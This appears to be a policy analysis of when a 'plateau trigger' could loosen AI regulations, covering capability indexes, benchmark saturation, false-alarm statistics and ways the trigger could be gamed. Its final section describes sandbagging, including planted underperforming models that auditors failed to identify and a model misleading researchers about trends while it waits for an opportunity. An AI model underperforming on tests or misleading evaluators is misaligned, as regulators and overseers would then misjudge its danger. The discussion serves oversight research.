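Evidence of a plateau should cover models from every developer. In a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled, so a rule that followed only one company could have missed a surge at the other. The evidence should also cover unreleased models, because the public will eventually encounter whatever a company has already built. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted Anthropic's version of the index with unreleased models included. The trend line rises by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay (2026) in *dprkay's Shortform*.

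The capability measured should depend on the rule's purpose. A general index suits a rule requiring notice of large training runs. For a rule requiring repeated tests of whether models help people make pathogens, F should be the best result on tests of that specific ability.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, and that without one nobody can establish that AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall". Suppose the longest task a model can do rises by 10 hours each year, from 10 hours to 20, then 30, then 40. Progress is constant in hours, but the yearly growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. This is a serious problem for a rule that loosens when growth halves. It matters less for a rule that requires growth near zero, because a score that doesn't change is flat on any scale.

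### How the main measures work

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind ECI. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI finds the parameter values that best fit all the known results. It can then compare two models even if they have no benchmarks in common, provided that results from other models link those benchmarks.

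The index measures only what its benchmarks test. Epoch AI checked four measures for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in all but one. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers hadn't concentrated on training models for those conditions.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In the original version, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR timed people on software, machine-learning and basic computer tasks, and ran each model about eight times on each task. It then fitted a curve that works like this:

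P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours might have an 80% horizon of only 3 hours, depending on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A rule that uses horizons to detect a plateau would therefore have to name the success rate.

The time horizon is easier to understand than an index score, but people can easily overinterpret it because most of the original tasks had answers that a computer could check. In its *Notes*, METR reports that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

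Pretraining loss measures the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Testers give the model N pieces of text that it hasn't seen and calculate

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that really came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and published the company's own figures as a first step.

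Loss has stayed informative while many benchmarks became too easy. But as Kaplan (2026) points out for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This is a large omission, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a regulator could follow one company's trend but couldn't easily compare companies.

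Direct tests come closest to measuring the danger, but they are slow and noisy. For biology, the most convincing method is a randomised trial that gives some novices a model and others only the internet, then compares how many complete a laboratory task. Suppose 5% succeed with the internet and 10% with the model. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A trial with 50 people in each group would probably find no clear difference, and a careless reader could mistake two such results in a row for a plateau.

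Cyber tests are quicker, since a computer can run a simulated attack many times and count the steps a model completes. But they can miss a model's ability to find weaknesses that nobody knew about. In a METR note, Cunningham and Rush instead looked for faster progress in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records show changes late, but they have no maximum score.

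For AI research, METR has asked models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of test measures judgment, which automatic scoring mostly misses, but the results depend on who the judges are.

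### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark near its maximum score imitates a plateau. Take one with a difficulty of 140 and a sharpness (a) of 0.2, and four models that are each 10 points more capable than the last:

| Capability | Score | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | |
| 150 | 88% | 38 percentage points |
| 160 | 98% | 10 percentage points |
| 170 | 99.8% | Less than 2 percentage points |

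Real benchmarks are worse than this because some of the answers in the official key are wrong. If 3% are wrong, a perfect model would score about 97%, and so would all its successors. Progress is also hard to see when a benchmark is far too difficult. A model with a capability of 110 would score about 0.2% on the example benchmark and could improve considerably before anyone noticed.

METR's time horizon ran into the first problem in early 2026. METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks used to measure it had taken people eight hours or less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that it had become very hard to tell models at this level apart. Later models might have got much the same vague result on those tasks, but METR added much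 longer and more open-ended ones in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

An index like ECI can still measure progress after some of its benchmarks saturate, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones. A plateau rule should therefore require these additions. For instance, it could count a flat result only if the best model still scored between 20% and 80% on several of the tests, and if skilled people had shown that higher scores were possible. Scores stuck at 60% for two years on such tests would be good evidence of a real limit. Scores stuck at 97% would not be, because a harder test would be needed to measure any further improvement.

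### Stalls that come separately

People who say that AI has stalled may mean any of five things, each of which can happen without the others: developers have stopped increasing the compute they use, one training method has stopped producing gains, test scores are flat, dangerous abilities have stopped growing, or AI has stopped changing anything outside the laboratory.

Compute, data and spending are inputs, and capability can keep growing when compute stalls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every six to eight months. At that rate, if the largest training runs stayed the same size for two years, better algorithms alone would be worth an 8- to 16-fold increase in compute. Companies could also spend ten times as much and get very little extra capability.

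At OpenAI, one training method stalled while others advanced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, ECI scores rose from 126 to 153, mostly because of reinforcement learning and reasoning. A trigger based on pretraining loss would have loosened the rules during one of the fastest periods of progress so far.

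A dangerous ability can also change at a different rate from the average. METR's November results show uneven progress, with coding still improving exponentially while models failed to produce one useful evaluation. An index could rise for years on coding and mathematics while models' ability to help with laboratory work stayed flat. The greater worry for a regulator who relies on the index alone is that a developer could train a model on laboratory protocols and make it much more dangerous without moving the index, because biology makes up so little of it.

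Real-world effects often lag behind scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecast. If scores stopped rising, real-world effects could keep growing for years as companies learned to use existing models.

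### Where the measures stood in late 2026

The most striking recent measurement is OpenAI's pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its recent models below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

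The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a four- to tenfold increase, depending on how METR fits the trend. OpenAI's test text was only a small set of its own code, and Mowshowitz relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

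Neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that gains in this skill had been raising benchmark scores while loss was flat.

| Measure | Latest reading | Compared with the recent past |
|---|---|---|
| ECI record | About 14 points a year (data to September 2026) | Steady since late 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Still growing exponentially on tasks that a computer can check | No slowdown |
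| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling by 0.156 a year | About seven times faster |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Falling | Probably faster |
| METR's capability index | Rising | No break in the trend in early 2026 |

None of these readings is close to a plateau. The disagreement is about whether growth is steady or speeding up. With g at 2 points a year, a downward trigger could fire only after ECI growth had fallen to a seventh of its current pace and stayed there for two years. Even a stall that began today could not set off the trigger before December 2028.

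Flat periods in the loss figures can also be misleading. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI's loss dropped suddenly because the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years' worth of research at once, in a model that arrived around March 2026. This hasn't been proved, but it fits the timing. If it's right, the loss had stayed flat partly because OpenAI hadn't yet applied that research, and anyone who had treated the flat period as the end of progress in pretraining would have loosened the rules just before the drop.

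### A stall that the rule itself produced

Rules can also create backlogs, so slow progress under a limit on compute, like the international cap that Finke imagines, is not evidence that the limit is unneeded. To judge that, regulators would have to know how fast capabilities would grow without the limit, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose capabilities would grow by 14 points a year without a cap, half from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. A cap that froze the size of runs would cut growth to 7 points. A regulator who compared 7 with 14 might conclude that AI progress was stalling, even though growth without the cap would still be 14 points. If growth under the cap fell to 1 point, algorithmic progress would seem to have stalled, but raising the cap could still restore the 7 points a year from larger runs.

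Regulators could get some idea of the hidden growth by looking at training runs below the cap, in two ways:

- They could compare runs of the same size in different years. If this year's small models beat last year's, algorithms are still improving.
- They could compare runs of different sizes in the same year. If models trained with 1%, 10% and 100% of the permitted compute score 120, 130 and 140, more compute would probably add more capability, and the cap is holding growth back. If they score 138, 139.5 and 140, the cap probably isn't doing much.

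The second comparison is more useful for deciding whether to raise a cap, but it requires extrapolating past the largest run anyone has made. Developers also hold the best data and have reasons to keep it private. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could at least see that evidence, and a regulator would need a legal right to the same access.

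A limit on pretraining loss would distort the evidence differently. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss would then flatten because of the agreement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the effect on capability from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year of the best open models overall. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a loss limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's objections, adds that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and could use the wait to find better training methods, which would produce a jump once the limit moved.

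A rule can temporarily keep released models' scores from rising even if it doesn't slow research. If a new law made developers wait six months before releasing a frontier model, the best released score might not move during that time, while the companies' internal models would gain another 7 points at the current pace. This is another reason to count unreleased models, and to restart the two-year clock whenever a new rule changes when or how developers release models.

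### Evidence to require together

A trigger for loosening would be reasonably safe only if an evaluator found all of the following over the same two years:

1. The best score on a general index, unreleased models included, grew by less than 2 points a year, and the top of the interval was also low.
2. The tests behind the index still had room for higher scores.
3. Direct tests of the danger that the rule addresses showed no meaningful increase, and were large enough to have detected one.
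4. Some evidence from outside benchmarks agreed, such as pretraining loss, the rate of AI-made discoveries or companies' records of their own use.
5. Developers kept trying, with compute and research spending at least holding steady.
6. Comparisons of training runs gave no sign that a rule was holding growth back.

Loss and a benchmark index are worth combining because they fail in different circumstances. OpenAI's loss was flat while its benchmark scores climbed, and in 2026 its loss fell sharply with no matching change in the index. Either measure alone would have been misleading at some point in the last three years. Combining two benchmark indexes would help much less, because they share many of the same tests and could saturate together.

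The fifth condition matters because flat capabilities are much better evidence of a real obstacle when effort is rising than when investment is falling. If investors lose patience and spending collapses, capability growth would probably slow whether or not the technology could still improve, and it could resume as soon as funding returned.

Requiring all the conditions at once will sometimes keep a rule in place after a real plateau has begun. This seems acceptable for testing and reporting duties, since it means some extra paperwork and evaluation. A limit on development can rarely meet all the conditions, because a binding cap fails the sixth by design. Such a limit needs a different reason to loosen, such as better safeguards or proof that larger models would be safe.

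## How often a plateau trigger would be wrong

Since 2022, well-informed people have said several times that AI progress was stalling, and each time the best models kept improving. A regulator with a plateau trigger could make the same mistake. The risk depends mostly on how long the regulator waits before loosening the rules and how regularly companies release new models.

### Three announcements of a stall

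In April 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models had reached diminishing returns. The data supported his claim, because the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) had barely risen in the 13 months since GPT-4's release.

In November 2024, evidence of a slowdown came from inside the companies. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV described diminishing returns at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, partly because new, high-quality human-written text was getting hard to find. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on its predecessor by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI researchers saw no gain in areas such as coding, according to Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading believer in bigger training runs, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had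 plateaued. On the policy side, Sparks (2024) wrote in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* that evidence was mounting that the era of exponential growth might be ending.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Five days later, The New Yorker published *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), in which the computer scientist Cal Newport called GPT-5 the latest product to suggest that progress had stalled. He argued that companies had turned to post-training (further training of a finished model on particular kinds of task) because pretraining no longer brought worthwhile gains, and that the gains from post-training were narrower. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a blog post about the article, Newport also pointed to lukewarm reviews and a petition by more than 4,000 users who wanted an older model back. An article in The Conversation (2025) suggested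 that GPT-5 might mark a turn away from ever more complicated models.

Epoch AI's scores show what happened over the following year:

| When people announced a stall | ECI record at the end of that month | Record a year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 127.6 | 147.1 | 19.5 |
| November 2024 | 136.6 | 153.1 | 16.4 |
| August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 12.5 |

GPT-5 looked disappointing partly because of its timing. It scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but almost 24 points above GPT-4. A column in the Oman Observer, *How GPT-5 surprised me*, noted at the time that OpenAI had released so many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 that nobody felt the full jump. By January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison was describing the models released in November 2025 as an inflection point, after which many harder coding problems became solvable.

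The sceptics did have a point that the index can't confirm or refute. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

These announcements haven't stopped. In November 2026, a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded that scaling was hitting limits (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Later that month, OpenAI published its pretraining record. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026)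 took it as confirmation that pretraining, a supposedly exhausted method, was still producing gains.

### When one source of gains slows

The reports of November 2024 were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI. The company released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the model scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. If gw's account is correct, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. But it was a mistake to infer that capabilities would stall too. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 in September 2024, two months before the reports.

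Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote during this change and avoided that mistake. He thought pretraining might be reaching a limit, possibly because of a shortage of data. The data explanation was slightly puzzling even then, since leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion of the world's estimated 300 trillion tokens. But he noted that capabilities were still improving and that companies were investing heavily in other methods, such as letting models reason for longer before answering.

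Caputo worried that compute thresholds assume pretraining is the main source of progress. If other methods took over, the thresholds would stop tracking the danger just as those methods increased it. A downward trigger based on pretraining loss would have the same flaw. He thought existing rules would cope well with a real stall because there would be few new frontiers to govern. He also expected any cap on capabilities to be temporary.

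### A time when progress did slow

AI has been through slowdowns before, so people who expect another have some precedent. In the 1980s companies sold "expert systems", programs that applied large sets of handwritten rules. Some were useful, such as XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed. But the rules were expensive to maintain, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and the field entered several years of reduced interest and funding now known as an AI winter.

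Chess computers kept improving throughout, and one beat the world champion in 1997. Research funding also dried up, so a trigger that required steady investment wouldn't have fired. Still, the leading commercial approach to AI had reached its limits and stayed there for years.

Historians usually count one earlier winter, in the 1970s. Two winters in about 70 years means one began in roughly 3% of years. Together they lasted perhaps a fifth of the period, although people disagree about when the later one ended. The calculation below uses a figure between these two, a 10% chance that a stall is under way when a regulator tests for one.

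### How noise can look like a stall

Suppose an index really grows by 15 points a year, close to the 15.5 that Epoch AI estimated for April 2024 to December 2025. A regulator reads the index every quarter, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The regulator fits a straight line to the readings and declares a stall if the line's slope is below 7.5 points a year, half the normal pace.

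The standard error of the slope is

σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where σ is the error in one reading, tᵢ is the time of each reading in years, and t̄ is the average time. Over one year there are five readings, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Their squared distances from the middle add up to 0.625, so the standard error is 3 / √0.625, or about 3.8 points a year. The true slope of 15 is 7.5 above the threshold, which is 1.98 standard errors. In a normal distribution, a result falls that far below the true value about 2.4% of the time. This is the false-alarm rate.

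Half a year contains only three readings. Their squared distances add up to 0.125, which raises the standard error to 8.5 and puts the threshold just 0.88 standard errors away. The false-alarm rate is then about 19%.

If growth has stopped, the true slope is zero. That is also 7.5 points from the threshold, so the regulator misses a real stall as often as they declare a false one.

If the regulator ran 1,000 one-year tests, 100 of them during a real stall, it would correctly declare a stall in about 98 of those 100. Noise would produce about 22 false declarations in the other 900, so 98 of the 120 declarations, or 82%, would be right. With half-year tests, there would be 81 correct declarations and 170 false ones, so only 32% would be right.

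| Period | Readings | Standard error (points a year) | False alarms | A declaration is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 3 | 8.5 | 19% | 32% |
| One year | 5 | 3.8 | 2.4% | 82% |
| Two years | 9 | 1.5 | Under one in a million | Almost always |

The 82% depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of tests take place during a stall. If only 3% do, a one-year declaration is right 56% of the time, and if 20% do, 91% of the time. Two people who agree about the data could therefore disagree about whether to loosen a rule because one finds another AI winter more plausible.

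Assuming an error of 3 points is also somewhat pessimistic. The intervals that Epoch AI publishes for leading models imply a standard deviation of about 1.8, which would cut the false-alarm rate to about 7% over half a year and 0.06% over a year. If noise were the only problem, a one-year test would be good enough for many purposes.

### Late releases and repeated tests

The larger problem is that the record rises only when a company releases a better model. Suppose capability still grows by 15 points a year, but the public sees a single 15-point jump every 12 months. Half the half-year periods then contain no jump, and the false-alarm rate for the half-year test rises from 19% to 41%. The one-year test always includes a jump, but a jump near the beginning or end of the year has less effect on the fitted line, so the false-alarm rate rises from 2.4% to 6%.

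If the companies then take 15 months between jumps, one year in five has no jump. The false-alarm rate for the one-year test rises to about 20%, and a plateau declaration is right only 35% of the time, even though the only change in the technology is that each new model arrives three months later.

Real data show the same weakness. Readings of the ECI record on May 10, August 10 and November 10, 2025 would have been 147.1, 150.0 and 150.3, a slope of 6.5 points a year, which is low enough to count as a stall under the half-year test. Eight days after the last reading, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1. If the regulator had instead taken readings on April 1, July 1 and October 1, the slope would have been 10.7 points a year, too high to count as a stall.

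The one-year test would have failed more badly in 2024. Growth was slower then, so a regulator would have set a lower threshold, perhaps 3 or 4 points a year. But the fitted slope from April 2023 to April 2024 was only 0.3 points a year, so the regulator would have declared a stall on April 1, 2024. Epoch AI's best estimate of when growth nearly doubled is April 8, although its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024. A two-year test would probably have avoided this mistake, because the record rose by about 4 points a year over those two years, which included the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

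Researchers can reduce this problem when they study past releases. In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI drew a straight line between each record-breaking model and the next, so that a cluster of releases didn't look like faster progress. A regulator can't draw a line from the current record to the next one, because nobody knows when the next record will come or how high it will be. The test period should therefore be clearly longer than the longest plausible gap between major releases.

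Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely, and a single one is enough to set off an automatic trigger. A regulator who runs the one-year test once a year for ten years has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.976^10) of at least one false alarm, even if growth never slows. If they run it every quarter, the chance is more than half.

The regulator can fix this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. To keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5% over 40 quarterly tests, it must limit the risk on each test to 0.125%. In the one-year example, that means lowering the threshold from 7.5 points a year to about 3.5. The regulator would then miss a complete stall 18% of the time on any one test, but would probably catch it a few quarters later.

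*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used simulated data to test a similar method for detecting sudden acceleration. When the simulated growth was perfectly steady, the method still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. The paper recommends treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, which would be sensible for a stall too.

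### How sure a regulator has to be

No test will be right every time, so lawmakers have to decide how much certainty is enough. Let p be the probability that the stall is real, B the benefit of loosening a rule when it is, and L the loss from loosening when it isn't. Loosening is worthwhile on average if

pB − (1 − p)L > 0

which is the same as

p > L / (L + B)

If L equals B, loosening is justified only when the probability is above 50%. This might apply to reporting schedules, where a mistake means officials learn something a few weeks late. The one-year test reaches 82% in the simple example, so loosening would be justified. With B set at 1, each declaration brings an average gain of about 0.64. The half-year test reaches only 32%, so acting on it would do more harm than good.

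If L is nine times B, the probability has to be above 90%. That ratio seems more reasonable for outside testing before release, where a mistake could let a dangerous model through. The one-year test then falls short, and acting on it would lose about 0.8 per declaration on average. Another quarter of flat readings would raise the probability to about 96%, which is enough to pass. Companies would only have to continue the extra testing for those three months.

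These probabilities assume regular releases. With 15 months between jumps, the one-year test's 35% isn't enough even when L equals B.

Nobody can measure L or B precisely, and AI companies and safety groups would give very different figures. But with the formula, they can argue about something specific. Someone who wants to loosen a rule on 60% confidence has to believe that loosening it wrongly would do at most one and a half times as much harm as loosening it correctly would do good.

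### Would the rules ever loosen?

Strict standards for declaring a stall could keep a rule in place forever. If a regulator requires six independent kinds of evidence, and each has a 90% chance of showing up during a real stall, all six will show up only 53% of the time (0.9^6). A cautious official could also keep asking for another quarter of data. Companies that accepted a strict rule because it was supposed to loosen might then never see it loosened.

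A stall worth responding to should last long enough to pass a slow test. The AI winters lasted for years, so a two-year test would have used up a large part of one but still left time to benefit from lighter rules. The 13 flat months after GPT-4 would have ended before the test did, so the rules would correctly have stayed in place.

Regulators could also loosen rules in small, reversible steps, but a smaller step doesn't by itself lower the standard of proof. If removing a quarter of the testing instead of all of it cuts both L and B to a quarter, L / (L + B) stays the same. A small step needs less evidence only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the benefit. A regulator could start by dropping tests that have never found a problem, or by loosening rules only for models that differ little from ones already in use.

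Reversing a mistake quickly helps more. Suppose L is nine times B because a wrongly loosened rule would stay loose for two years. If a re-tightening clause tightened the rule again after three months, and the harm built up evenly over time, L would fall to an eighth, or 1.125 times B. The required probability would drop from 90% to 53%, and the one-year test would be good enough again.

Three months may be realistic, since the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* usually detected a doubling of growth within two to three months in simulations with moderately noisy data. The method's many false alarms would matter less for this purpose, because each would only bring back some testing for a while. The regulator would still need to see new models promptly, including unreleased ones.

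This doesn't work for irreversible decisions, such as letting a company publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If L were 99 times B, the probability of a stall would have to be above 99%. The two-year test passes easily, but only because the calculation leaves out saturated benchmarks and unreleased models. The chance that one of these has misled the regulator is surely above 1%. The critics are right that a stall wouldn't loosen the rule for such decisions, and it shouldn't.

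## Hidden capabilities and the gaming of a downward trigger

Even a slow, careful test for a plateau depends on official scores accurately measuring what the best models can do. Once flat scores bring lighter duties, some people gain by keeping scores flat. The argument's third premise is that nobody can do this easily.

A false stall could arise in four ways. A developer could withhold its best model. It could also run official tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, which is called weak elicitation. A model could underperform without anyone at the company intending it. A state could conceal a whole programme.

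### How much would have to stay hidden

To fake a plateau, developers would have to hide a growing amount of ability. If every model scored 10 points below its true level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the record would still rise by about 14 points a year. To hold measured growth below 2 points a year for two years, developers would have to hide more than 24 points by the end, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They would then have to hide still more, because a jump in the record would set off the re-tightening clause.

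A developer that cared only about money would do this if

S > C + qP

where S is what lighter duties save, C is the cost of hiding, q is the chance of discovery and P is the penalty. Suppose lighter testing would save a company $20 million a year, and its best model would earn $5 billion a year. Each month that the company held the model back would cost it over $400 million, so withholding the model to save on testing would be absurd. Low scores in official tests cost almost nothing, though, because the company can still sell the model at full strength.

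The temptation to game the trigger is also greater the more burdensome the rule is. A rule that delayed every release by six months could cost this company $2.5 billion in sales per model.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers already hold back their best models for other reasons. Acharya and Delaney report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and that the public would have to wait months for it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

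By November 2026 the gap between public and unreleased models looked larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally.

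A steady delay in releasing models does little harm to a plateau test. If every model came out six weeks late, the public record would lag slightly but rise at the same pace. A delay that keeps getting longer is more dangerous. If companies held back their best models because they were too dangerous to release, the public record would go flat while the internal models kept improving. A trigger that counted only released models would then loosen the rules, even if no company had lied. The internal models could also pose risks. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

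A developer that withheld a model would keep its methods secret and could use the model to build the next one, but it would give up sales and might lose customers to a rival. Outsiders could find out about the model if the developer published a result that no public model could produce, or if employees talked about it.

### Tests that ask too little

Weak elicitation is harder to notice because the tester is testing the right model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work. On the harder of two sets of questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software bug, and counting the failed runs as wrong answers halves it. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain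 part of the gap. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

Measured capability also depends on how much computing testers allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens per attempt as benchmarks usually allow. Scores rose substantially in mathematics, cybersecurity and several other areas. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate each generation's capabilities by more than it did the previous generation's.

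This is how a poor test could produce a plateau. In a made-up example, three successive models take the same test with a small and a large budget:

| Model | Score with a small budget | Score with a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 45% |
| Second | 42% | 60% |
| Third | 43% | 75% |

An official tester that could use only the small budget would see progress stop. A developer that wanted this result could limit the tester's access and not disclose which scaffold works best. Customers would still get the full model, so they might reveal the problem by achieving more with it than the tester did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish the conditions of each test along with the score, so that others know what the test left out.

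Testers can protect a plateau test by rerunning old and new models under the same conditions, across a wide range of token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues advise. The compute required is a problem, since a single attempt in their longest cyber test could use up to 100 million tokens.

### Models that underperform

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test, by a model or by the developer who prepares it. When a model does it without being told to, the developer may not know. Anthropic has argued that pretending to be weak wouldn't serve most of the goals that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) might have, because people use a weak model less and trust it with less. METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because it thought such a model might benefit from misleading researchers about long-term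 trends, which a plateau trigger depends on, while it waited for a better opportunity.

Models can underperform when asked to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to aim for a particular score on a knowledge test. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more prone to underperform. The experiment doesn't show that models would do this unprompted.

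Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well people can detect the problem. In an exercise led by AISI, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed in some tests. A second team had to work out which ones:

- In the first round, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one model of the five correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three normal ones.
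- In the second round, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But normal models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

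This ambiguity matters much less for a plateau trigger, because a regulator needs to know the best score a model can reach, not why its first score was low. Testers could train a copy of every model in the same way and record the higher of its scores before and after training. If training raised all the scores by about the same amount, it wouldn't distort the measured growth from one model to the next.

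This is encouraging, but the exercise was small. Both sandbagging models came from one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tests had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance that a team planted may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises on its own. Training on a task other than the one tested didn't work, so testers would need good examples for each dangerous ability they measure.

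### Programmes that a state conceals

A state that hid an advanced programme could gain a military lead while other countries wound down their monitoring because they believed growth had stopped. It would have to pay for chips, electricity and researchers without earning anything from customers. Satellite images, chip purchases, power use or a defector might reveal the programme.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns about "dark compute", meaning chips outside any monitoring agreement. A government has physical access to its data centres and could tamper with monitoring equipment or its supply chain, so checks that work on a company may not work on a state. This problem matters most for an international limit, because a domestic testing duty wouldn't have covered a foreign military model anyway. Even so, officials unaware of such a model might misjudge how much time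 defenders had.

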